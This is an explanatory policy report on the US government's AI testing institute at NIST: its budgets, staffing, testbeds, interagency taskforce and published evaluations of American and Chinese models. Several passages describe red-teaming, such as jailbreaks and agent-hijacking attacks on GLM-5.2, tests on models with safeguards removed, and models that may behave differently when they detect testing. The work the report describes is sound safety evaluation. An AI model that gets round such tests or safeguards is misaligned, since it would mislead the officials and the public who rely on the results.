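Congress never passed a regular spending act for fiscal 2025. On March 15, 2025, Trump signed a stopgap that held most accounts at the 2024 level for the rest of the fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025) records a $223 million cut to NIST's research account, equal to the amount provided for local projects the previous year. The laboratories kept their $857.2 million, but the $47.7 million was not included.

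The year-long stopgap also changed who decided how to divide NIST's money. It had no new explanatory statement setting the amounts, so the agency drew up a spending plan. According to Szakal, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office then review the plan, and Congress must approve it before the money reaches NIST. In June 2025, with less than four months of the fiscal year left, his timeline still gave only an estimated date for congressional approval.

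That plan included $10 million for AI. This was probably the same $10 million that FedScoop attributes to the institute, although NIST described the money as being for AI research and standards generally.

NIST was also losing staff at the time. By May 2025 about 420 employees had left through buyouts, early retirement and the dismissal of probationary staff, who are mostly recent hires. NIST's figure covers the whole agency, but an office less than two years old must have had many recent hires.

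NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows the effect on the AI program. In fiscal 2025 the program had 81 posts but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff. It committed $38.2 million of its $51 million, leaving $12.8 million uncommitted, which is more than the institute's whole appropriation.

This complicates the argument that the institute mainly needs a larger appropriation. Some of the money must have gone unspent because it arrived late in the year, and NIST could keep whatever it had not spent because its research funds do not expire. But an agency that can't fill its existing posts will not build a strong testing team just because Congress doubles its budget. It would also need the faster hiring and higher pay in the House and Senate bills.

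### Fiscal 2026: a headline increase and a smaller laboratory budget

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the first from Trump's second term, requested no increases and proposed cutting laboratory programs by $125 million and 556 positions from their 2024 level. NIST said the cuts would let it concentrate on priorities such as AI and quantum science.

Appropriators in both chambers rejected the proposed cut. A House subcommittee approved $1.28 billion for NIST, MeriTalk reported, and the Senate Appropriations Committee approved $1.605 billion. The final act, which Trump signed on January 23, 2026, provided $1.847 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, a summary of the final text, describes this as rejecting the proposed $150 million cut to research and standards.

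The total is correct, but it makes NIST look much richer than it became. It rose by $690 million in a year, and $663 million of that was for local projects. Building maintenance got another $40 million. Funding for the laboratories fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, according to the table in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal 2026).

Within that smaller sum, Congress protected AI funding with the $55 million minimum and left the institute's ceiling unchanged. NIST's 2026 spending plan was still under review in the executive branch in mid-June, almost five months after Trump signed the act, according to Gates and Szakal's presentation.

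### Fiscal 2027: more for the institute, less for its neighbors

For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $73 million for AI at NIST, $17 million more than in 2026. Of the increase, $16.1 million would expand the institute's work and $0.9 million would cover inflation and other adjustments, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for the July hearing with Kratsios. NIST's budget paper divides the expansion into $11 million for rapid tests of American and foreign models and $5 million for research and published evaluations, including work to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

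The request would raise the institute's funding to $27 million, from what NIST calls an existing base of $11 million. That base is $1 million above the ceiling in the 2026 statement, perhaps because NIST had already added the adjustments. Gates and Szakal's slides give the new total as $28 million, which seems to include the adjustments twice. Lofgren's amendment would also have left the institute $28 million after the loan repayment, so she may have been trying to authorize the administration's request.

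NIST promised that with the budget increase it would publish eight reports on tests of frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year by 2029. Without the increase, it forecast four reports in 2027. The institute stopped publishing its test reports within months of that promise, and a larger budget alone would not make it resume.

The same request would cut NIST's laboratory funding by $114.7 million, or about 14 percent, to $729.2 million. AI is the only research program that would grow. Biotechnology would lose about a third of its funding, and cybersecurity would lose a little. The institute tests models for risks in both areas, and because it is small, it has to borrow expertise from NIST's laboratories. The cuts could therefore offset some of the gain in its own budget.

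The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on May 13 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill lists $1 billion for NIST research, but only $725.4 million of that remains after local projects. Committee Democrats calculate that this is a cut of $119 million. The remaining amount is slightly less than the administration requested for the laboratories, so the House could fund the full AI increase only by accepting cuts elsewhere at least as deep as those the administration proposed.

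NIST competes for this money with the other agencies in the same bill, including NASA, the Justice Department and the National Science Foundation. A higher authorization for the institute would not ease that competition. COSSA (2026), an association that lobbies for social science research, found that the House bill would also cut the foundation's budget by about 20 percent.

Gates and Szakal's mid-June table has a column for the House bill but none for a Senate bill. Cole's proposal to extend the temporary spending law to March 19, 2027, includes no full-year funding for the Commerce Department.

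If Congress adopts the continuing resolution, NIST will probably be funded at about the 2026 rate for nearly half of fiscal 2027. During that time, the institute could not count on the requested $16 million and would be unwise to offer permanent jobs based on it. If a full-year appropriations act then passed late, NIST would have to draw up another spending plan and wait for approval.

### How many specialists $10 million can employ

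NIST's 2027 budget paper gives enough detail for an estimate. It lists the 34 posts the institute's increase would fund, including AI research scientists, evaluation scientists and specialists in offensive cybersecurity. The average salary is about $146,000, and benefits add 37 percent. The paper also budgets $11 million for other costs, such as research contracts, equipment, utilities and outside services.

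| What the $10 million pays for | Yearly cost per person | People employed |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits only | $199,000 | 50 |
| Salaries at twice the average, with benefits | $399,000 | 25 |
| Salaries, benefits and other costs in NIST's planned proportions | $522,000 | 19 |
| The same costs in a first year, with a quarter of the posts' time unfilled | $642,000 | 16 |

The last two rows are the most realistic, because testers need computers and contracts to do much testing. Their figures are based on the assumption that the institute's existing work costs about as much per person as the planned expansion. The ratio is similar for NIST's AI program as a whole, which had $56 million in fiscal 2026 for the equivalent of 82 full-time staff, or about 15 people per $10 million.

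Not all of them would be specialists. Five of the 34 posts are for managers, analysts and administrative staff. At that ratio, $10 million would employ about 14 to 16 technical specialists. They would have to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign models, standards and relations with every developer that has an agreement. Two or three people per subject could run a useful test, but they could not keep up with several companies releasing new models every few months.

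The estimate also assumes ordinary federal salaries. If the institute paid more to attract people from AI companies, the same budget would cover fewer staff.

### The $100 million estimate and the British institute

Obernolte's figure of nearly $100 million a year is about ten times the current appropriation and nearly four times the administration's request. At the rates in the last two rows, it would pay for roughly 160 to 190 employees. He has not published a calculation behind the figure.

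Kratsios now agrees with him more than before. He earlier favored standards work, which a small staff can do with help from industry, but in July he supported more resources, partly to recruit people who test models. His support did not commit the White House to more than the $27 million it had already requested.

The US institute is usually compared with the UK AI Security Institute. ABC News put the British institute's budget at eight times the American one's, which implies roughly $80 million a year, from a much smaller economy. The comparison is a little unfair to the United States, because NIST also does AI measurement research outside the institute and the Energy Department can run classified tests with its own staff. Counting all of NIST's AI work, $56 million in fiscal 2026, closes most of the funding gap.

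NIST's other AI work does not close the gap in testing capacity. Much of it concerns standards, guidance and general research, and the people who do it cannot simply switch to testing whether an unreleased model would help someone work with a pathogen. Obernolte's $100 million looks less extravagant beside the British figure, because Britain already spends close to that on an institute with a similar job.

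## What a government AI testbed consists of

The U.S. Senate text of the Future of AI Innovation Act defines a testbed as a "facility or mechanism, virtual or otherwise" for rigorous, transparent and repeatable testing. Both a room full of servers and a free program that anyone can download could meet that definition. A larger budget would let the institute buy computers and hire staff, but a testbed also needs things that other people control, such as an unreleased model or classified knowledge of weapons.

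### Computers, secure rooms and hidden questions

Testing a model takes far less computing than training one. The company Scale AI ran about 30 frontier models through DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). If each model answered each question once, Scale collected about 18,000 answers, which would probably cost thousands of dollars through the developers' ordinary online services. Testing AI agents costs more, because an agent may work on one task for hours and testers have to repeat each task several times.

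The government needs its own machines mainly when the test is secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment anyone produces it, so a model's correct answer could be classified too. Testers work in guarded rooms, on networks with no connection to the internet. Only people with the right clearance can read the results, so the engineers who built the model may not see them.

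Even unclassified test questions need some secrecy. Developers train models on vast amounts of web text, so a model may have memorized the answers to a published test. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so Scale kept the DualChem questions out of circulation. NIST (2026) uses hidden data in its AI Technology Evaluation program for the same reason. But testers who send hidden questions through a developer's online service may reveal them to the developer, unless the two sides have agreed on what the developer may record.

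Tests of hacking ability also need a simulated network, often called a cyber range. It might imitate a company's office, with mail servers, staff accounts and deliberate security flaws. Testers give an agent a goal, such as reaching a particular file, and record how far it gets. They have to seal the range off from real networks. Days before the White House finalized its voluntary hacking tests in August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

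### Dioptra, the software for running tests

Testers need software to send the questions, collect the answers and keep a record that lets others repeat the experiment. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence built Dioptra for this purpose. NIST says its modular design lets a researcher swap in a different model or dataset and rerun the same evaluation. The federal data catalog's entry for *Dioptra Test Platform* links it to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance under which organizations measure properties such as safety, privacy and fairness.

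Dioptra is free and open source. According to SC Magazine, NIST originally built it to measure attacks on image classifiers (models that label pictures), but researchers could adapt it to other systems, such as speech recognition. Scoring an image classifier is fairly easy because the label is either right or wrong. A chatbot's three-page answer about a chemical process is much harder to score because it takes a chemist to judge whether the process would work, and software like Dioptra cannot provide that expertise. Testers can use another AI model as a grader, but they still need experts to check a sample of its grades.

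### Four ways of reaching a model

What testers can learn about a model depends heavily on the access its developer gives them. The simplest form is an application programming interface (API), an online connection through which a program sends questions to a model on the developer's computers. The fullest is a copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model.

| Access | What testers can learn | Main difficulty |
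|---|---|---|
| API to the ordinary product | What a user could get from the model | A refusal may hide a dangerous ability |
| API to a copy with fewer safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse | The copy differs from the product the public will use |
| Permission to retrain the model | Which abilities someone could add or uncover | Testers can try only a few of the possible ways |
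| The weights | How the model works inside, and how it performs on a sealed network | A thief could copy the whole product, and the government must supply the computers |

Testers need both the ordinary product and a copy with fewer safeguards to determine whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or is only blocked from sharing it. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 dangerous questions correctly without its safeguards and two with them. The model has the knowledge, so the public's safety depends on the safeguards. A tester with only the ordinary product might conclude that the model lacked the knowledge. That mistake would be serious if someone later stole the weights, since a thief can run the model without the developer's filters.

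Developers "frequently" give the institute models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone can test those models without an agreement. Even with fuller access, test results can be wrong because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

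### The TRAINS Taskforce and its borrowed experts

The institute can't afford enough specialists to cover every threat, so it borrows much of the expertise it needs. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of federal agencies that it chairs.

The taskforce's founding members were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities among the taskforce's subjects. Members contribute specialists and equipment, and they develop new tests and carry out red-teaming together. By May 2026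 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State is one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024). The taskforce has no laboratory of its own. A chemist working on a test probably still works for the Energy Department, whose managers can reassign that person. NIST's announcement lists the taskforce's members and subjects but no particular test. It also gives no budget or staff numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much work the taskforce does.

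### A chemical test from start to finish

A test begins with a threat, which someone has to narrow to a question that an experiment can answer. For DualChem, Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. That is still far too broad, and a more useful question would be whether an untrained person could complete a particular step only with the model's help. Testers call this extra help uplift.

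Experts then write tasks that represent the threat. They might choose a harmless process that requires the same skills as a dangerous one, so that the test does not teach anyone to make a weapon. The DualChem questions cover chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Experts curated them, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Experts also need to write a test's scoring rules before they see any answers, or they may adjust the rules to fit the results.

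Next the testers get access to the model and record which version they have. They need to know whether it can search the web or run code, because the same model may do much better with those tools. They also need to let it try each task more than once. A model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts has about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a patient attacker can make that many.

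In DualChem, models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model scored about 67 percent. Models often identified that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, told FedScoop this surprised her most. She had expected models to refuse when risk was high and benefit was low, but their refusals didn't follow that pattern.

Testers need to compare a model's accuracy score with how well people do on the same questions. If a novice with a search engine can already answer 65 percent of them, a model that scores 67 percent adds little, but if the novice gets 10 percent, the same score is alarming. The best design randomly assigns novices to use either the model or only ordinary sources, then compares how many in each group complete the task. Testers may also include experts to show how close the assisted novices come to professional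 skill.

These trials need many participants. Suppose 20 percent of novices succeed without the model and 30 percent succeed with it. Testers would need nearly 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 50 in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 17 percentage points, which is larger than the 10-point effect. Testers with a small budget could easily find no significant uplift even when the model helps novices substantially.

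Question sets have smaller margins of error. With 600 questions, a score of 67 percent has a margin of about plus or minus 4 points, if the questions are a fair sample of the subject. NIST has published guidance on the statistical validity of such tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. But statistics can't correct for a poor choice of questions. A model might answer textbook chemistry questions correctly and fail at the practical work, or the reverse.

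The report should therefore give the score along with the model's version and tools, the number of attempts, the human comparison, the margin of error and the parts of the threat the test left out. NIST's other testing guidance is also based on the need to match the test to its purpose. In a draft NIST released for comment in August 2026, organizations design their own evaluations in four stages, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

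### ARIA, a test in public

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program shows how much a government can publish when it avoids dangerous subjects. Five organizations submitted seven AI applications to its pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST reached the applications through APIs and had them do three ordinary jobs, each of which stood in for a more serious risk:

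- discussing a television series without revealing the plot, in place of protecting private or dangerous information
- planning meals around a person's diet, in place of avoiding harm when a system adapts to its user
- planning a trip, in place of avoiding confident falsehoods

Each job had rules about what the application should and should not tell the user. Withholding permitted information also counted as a violation, so an application could not get a good score by refusing everything.

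NIST tested the applications at three levels. It sent them a fixed list of prompts, had red-teamers try to make them break their rules, and had other people use them normally. Seven annotators then made 1,582 judgments on 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into a score from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk. NIST (2025) includes three examples.

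| Application and job | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television plots | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because they did different jobs. Comparing scores within each row is more informative. Each application's overall score is the worst of its scores at the three levels, and each did worst at a different level. A testbed that only ran fixed prompts would have given Application A an excellent score, and one that only observed ordinary users would have missed most of Application C's problems.

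The numbers are rough, however. NIST left margins of error for later work, and it chose which questions would count toward the score after running the tests. The annotators' judgments were also hard to keep consistent. In the first set, 29 percent of the yes-or-no judgments found a violation. The share was 18 percent in a smaller set that NIST calls calibrated, presumably because the annotators had agreed on how to apply the question. The two sets may cover different conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole gap.

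Because the tasks were harmless, the prompts, instructions and questionnaires could be published, and nobody needed a security clearance. But harmless tasks also make the results a weak guide to dangerous subjects. Developers work hard to stop their models from helping with weapons and have little reason to put the same effort into protecting television plots, so an application could fail at one and do well at the other.

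### The nuclear tests with Anthropic

In April 2024, specialists at the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the pilot was due to run until February 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic had prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services. Anthropic believed no one had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before.

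The company did not disclose the specialists' findings. The prompts, answers and scale of the work are not public either, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous those models were.

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a model that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless.

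NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of these from examples that NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which confirmed that the results matched the correct labels. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent.

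Those three figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas hardly any real users ask about nuclear weapons. The test therefore gives better evidence about missed dangers than about false alarms. If Anthropic used 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless conversations would have about a one in five chance of flagging none of them. In use, the classifier did raise false alarms, for instance on conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic found that a second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless.

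The work produced a safeguard as well as a finding, which makes it the best public example of what an expert agency can add. It also depended on relations between one company and the government. In early 2026, President Trump moved against Anthropic, which had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement. An NNSA spokesperson then said the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. The dispute over military use could therefore have interrupted unrelated safety tests.

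### Agreements, clearances and trade secrets

Before testing starts, lawyers have to settle who owns each piece of information and who may see it. ARIA participants used a data transfer agreement, which NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* describes as covering software, access credentials and the data the applications generate. Scale works with the institute under a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint research. Under such a contract, the government can contribute staff and equipment but can't pay the company, and it can keep some results confidential for up to five years.

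Federal law already exempts trade secrets from public records requests, and a federal employee who discloses them without authority can be fired and imprisoned. The special exemptions in the House and Senate bills would leave less room for dispute over whether a document is exempt.

Security clearances protect the government's secrets, but they limit who can work on a test. A background investigation can take months, so an agency cannot quickly bring in an academic who has just found a better way to measure a model. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have cleared staff, secure facilities and government contracts.

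### Who receives a bad result

When the institute tests a model, it reports any bad result to the developer, which can fix the model, delay it or release it anyway. Evaluators from other agencies may also take part and give feedback through TRAINS. None of them can block the release because of a bad result.

The NSA plays a larger part in newer tests of hacking ability. A June 2026 executive order directed national security officials to build a classified benchmark. Participating developers are asked to give the government up to 30 days with any model that meets its threshold before selected "trusted partners" get access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies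 were taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

The public gets very little of this. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the institute to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In October, Scale still announced the DualChem results from its partnership with the institute. The administration later declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents on the testing framework, despite an agreement the two had reached after a lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

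| Program | Public | Classified or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Dioptra | Source code and instructions | Nothing in the software itself |
| ARIA pilot | Tasks, questionnaires, scoring method and example scores | Which applications received the example scores |
| TRAINS | Founding members and subjects | Individual tests, findings and budget |
| NNSA's work with Anthropic | Models tested and the classifier's accuracy | Red-teaming prompts and findings |
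| Hacking tests under the 2026 order | The officials in charge and the 30-day limit | Benchmark, threshold and participating companies |

Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a detailed report on how a model helps with building a weapon could help someone do it. Secrecy is harder to justify for the number of tests, the names of the agencies involved or the share of models that failed.

### What a statute can create

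A statute can create the office, better-paid posts and confidentiality rules proposed in the pending bills, and it can require an agency to report its costs. The Senate bill would require NIST to report, within a year of enactment, the total value of its agreements to reimburse the national laboratories. That total would give Congress a rough idea of what the laboratories' help costs, though it would also include work on new materials. The bill would also require a hackathon, where participants look for security flaws in AI systems.

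Congress could also make developers hand over their models, but the testbed section of the Senate bill states that it does not require anyone to disclose information. Developers would therefore decide which version of an unreleased model to provide and for how long.

Congress cannot provide other parts by passing a law. There is no method for measuring interpretability, and a deadline cannot produce one. Congress can raise salaries, but few people understand both chemical weapons and language models, and training more takes years. Recruiting nearly 600 novices and running a proper trial could take months, but the 2026 order gives the government at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it. Congress could lengthen that period, but developers would then have to hold back finished products for longer, and under a voluntary program they could refuse.

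## The institute's voluntary agreements and tests, 2024 to 2026

Five American developers have agreed to let the institute test their AI models, including models they have not released. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations. It has published fewer than ten reports, most of them on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The public therefore knows least about the tests that require a developer's consent.

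### The five agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the institute in August 2024, under the Biden administration. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. On May 5, 2026, the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the first two to match the Commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said they were "ongoing" and "reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding).

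The agreements let the institute evaluate models before and after release, do research with the developers and run tests in classified settings. NIST also expects the agreements to encourage "voluntary product improvements".

The government has not published the texts of the agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer has promised to submit every major model or only those it chooses, how long testers get, or who decides whether a result becomes public. The administration has not explained what it would do about a bad result. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website on the three new agreements without giving a reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

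The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, supported the arrangement. It told Nextgov/FCW (*Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*) that the institute was the right place for this work and that the federal government should lead it. The group cited national security, though a single federal tester would also spare its members separate tests in each state.

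The institute also has agreements with other kinds of organizations. NIST reports that under one with the General Services Administration, the institute helps evaluate AI that agencies might buy through a government platform called USAi. This work is close to what the TEST AI Act's sponsors want, and it did not require a statute.

### How far Chinese models lag

In its recent public reports, the institute has mostly measured how close Chinese models come to American ones. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek had reported results on par with American models that were two months old.

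The institute's figure is probably more reliable than DeepSeek's, because the institute chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and two of them used material that is not public. One was PortBench, the institute's own test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent on it, against 60 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 78 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The three models scored about the same on public mathematics tests.

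The institute turned nine scores into one lag using item response theory, a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. The institute found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results and put the abilities on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

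GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. The institute then compared abilities with release dates to estimate the lag in months.

The method's weakness is that it rates each model on a single overall ability. DeepSeek V4 was close to the frontier in mathematics but solved only about 32 percent of a set of hacking puzzles (estimated from part of the set), compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5. The institute weighted its five subjects equally, and different weights would have produced a different lag. The results are strong evidence that DeepSeek was behind, but much weaker evidence that it was exactly eight months behind.

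The next model the institute reported on, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall ability was similar to that of an OpenAI model six months older, and that its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42 percent on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6. The institute still agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding.

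Independent testing was useful in both cases because the developers' claims were too favorable. But the testers still took some of Z.ai's advice, using a prompt it supplied for the mathematics tests. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower.

### Tests of hacking ability

In July 2026 the institute and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot planned to publish its weights. A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. Neither government had the power to delay publication of the weights, but the report gave defenders brief advance warning.

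The testers used two main exercises. The first, ExploitBench, contains 41 real security flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version of the software and the patch that repairs it, and builds the most powerful attack it can. The second, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

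| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, in the GLM-5.2 report |
| Flaws that gave the attacker full control, of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network in ten attempts | Not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

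Kimi K3's single complete attack shows that a model with downloadable weights can break into a small, badly defended network on its own. But ten attempts are too few to tell how often the model would succeed, since one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

The simulated network was also easier than most real ones. Nobody was defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a path through it. UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. Small gaps between reports don't mean much, because GLM-5.2 had scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in the institute's own report, released six days earlier.

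These tests needed no agreement with Z.ai, but the comparison depended on the American developers' cooperation. The institute ran the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do, and Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. Without voluntary agreements, the institute would have had a much poorer idea of how far behind the Chinese models were.

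### Tests of safeguards

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused in ten longer tasks that required it to develop a working attack but did not sound malicious.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The institute measured whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The result therefore doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 would help a person make a biological weapon. Testing that would require an uplift trial with human participants.

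GLM-5.2 did well against agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection aimed at AI agents. None of 31 public attacks worked. When the institute used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones.

To compare safeguards, the institute tested the American models as the public gets them, with any filters their developers had added. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own rented servers, without whatever filters Z.ai adds to its online service, so the comparison is not a fair test of that service. CAISI (2026) acknowledges that people who run open models themselves can get around their safeguards. The results probably understate what someone can do with the downloaded weights, because a skilled user can retrain a model to stop refusing.

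### The 2025 and 2024 evaluations

The institute's first report on Chinese models, published in September 2025, covered three from DeepSeek. These models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which also warned of censorship. The institute used 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the evaluation.

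The finding on cost did not hold for DeepSeek V4, which the institute tested the following spring. V4 cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested two American models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They did so with the developers' consent, and both institutes published their findings. The reports are now mainly of historical interest because far more capable models have replaced these two. But they show that the American institute can publish a pre-deployment evaluation of an American model without losing the developer's cooperation.

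OpenAI and Anthropic objected that the American and British institutes use different tests, Raconteur reported. The objection is fair, because a company may have to prepare for both and the results are hard to compare. The joint test of Kimi K3 suggests that the two institutes can use the same exercises.

| Models | Report published | State of the model when tested | Developer's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
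| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Late 2024 | Unreleased | Given |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Weights public | Not needed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Weights public | Not needed |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Weights public | Not needed |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Released, with weights due within days | No agreement mentioned |

### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

The figure of more than 40 evaluations comes from the institute's announcement of May 5, 2026, and includes tests of advanced models that were unreleased at the time. The announcement gives the figure after describing tests both before and after release, so it is not a count of pre-deployment evaluations alone. The institute did not define an evaluation, so testing one model for hacking and then for biology could count as one or two.

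By that date the institute had published only a handful of its reports, about a tenth of the total. Since late 2024 it has generally published its findings on Chinese models and kept those on American models private. Most of the American scores published since then, such as Mythos Preview's result on ExploitBench, were included for comparison.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the institute to pause its public reports while the government put a new executive order into effect. The institute was to continue testing internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, links the pause to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

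Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked them to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products, and that open findings help other researchers.

The institute published its GLM-5.2 report three weeks after the letter and its Kimi K3 report six days later. NIST also lists a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The pause evidently did not cover every report on a Chinese model, so ABC News overstated it when it reported in November that the institute had "stopped publishing its research".

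Security could explain part of this difference, since attackers can test a downloadable model themselves and learn little from a government report on it. But the policy also suits an administration that wants to advertise an American lead. It leaves Americans better informed about the flaws of GLM-5.2 than about the flaws of the models most of them use.

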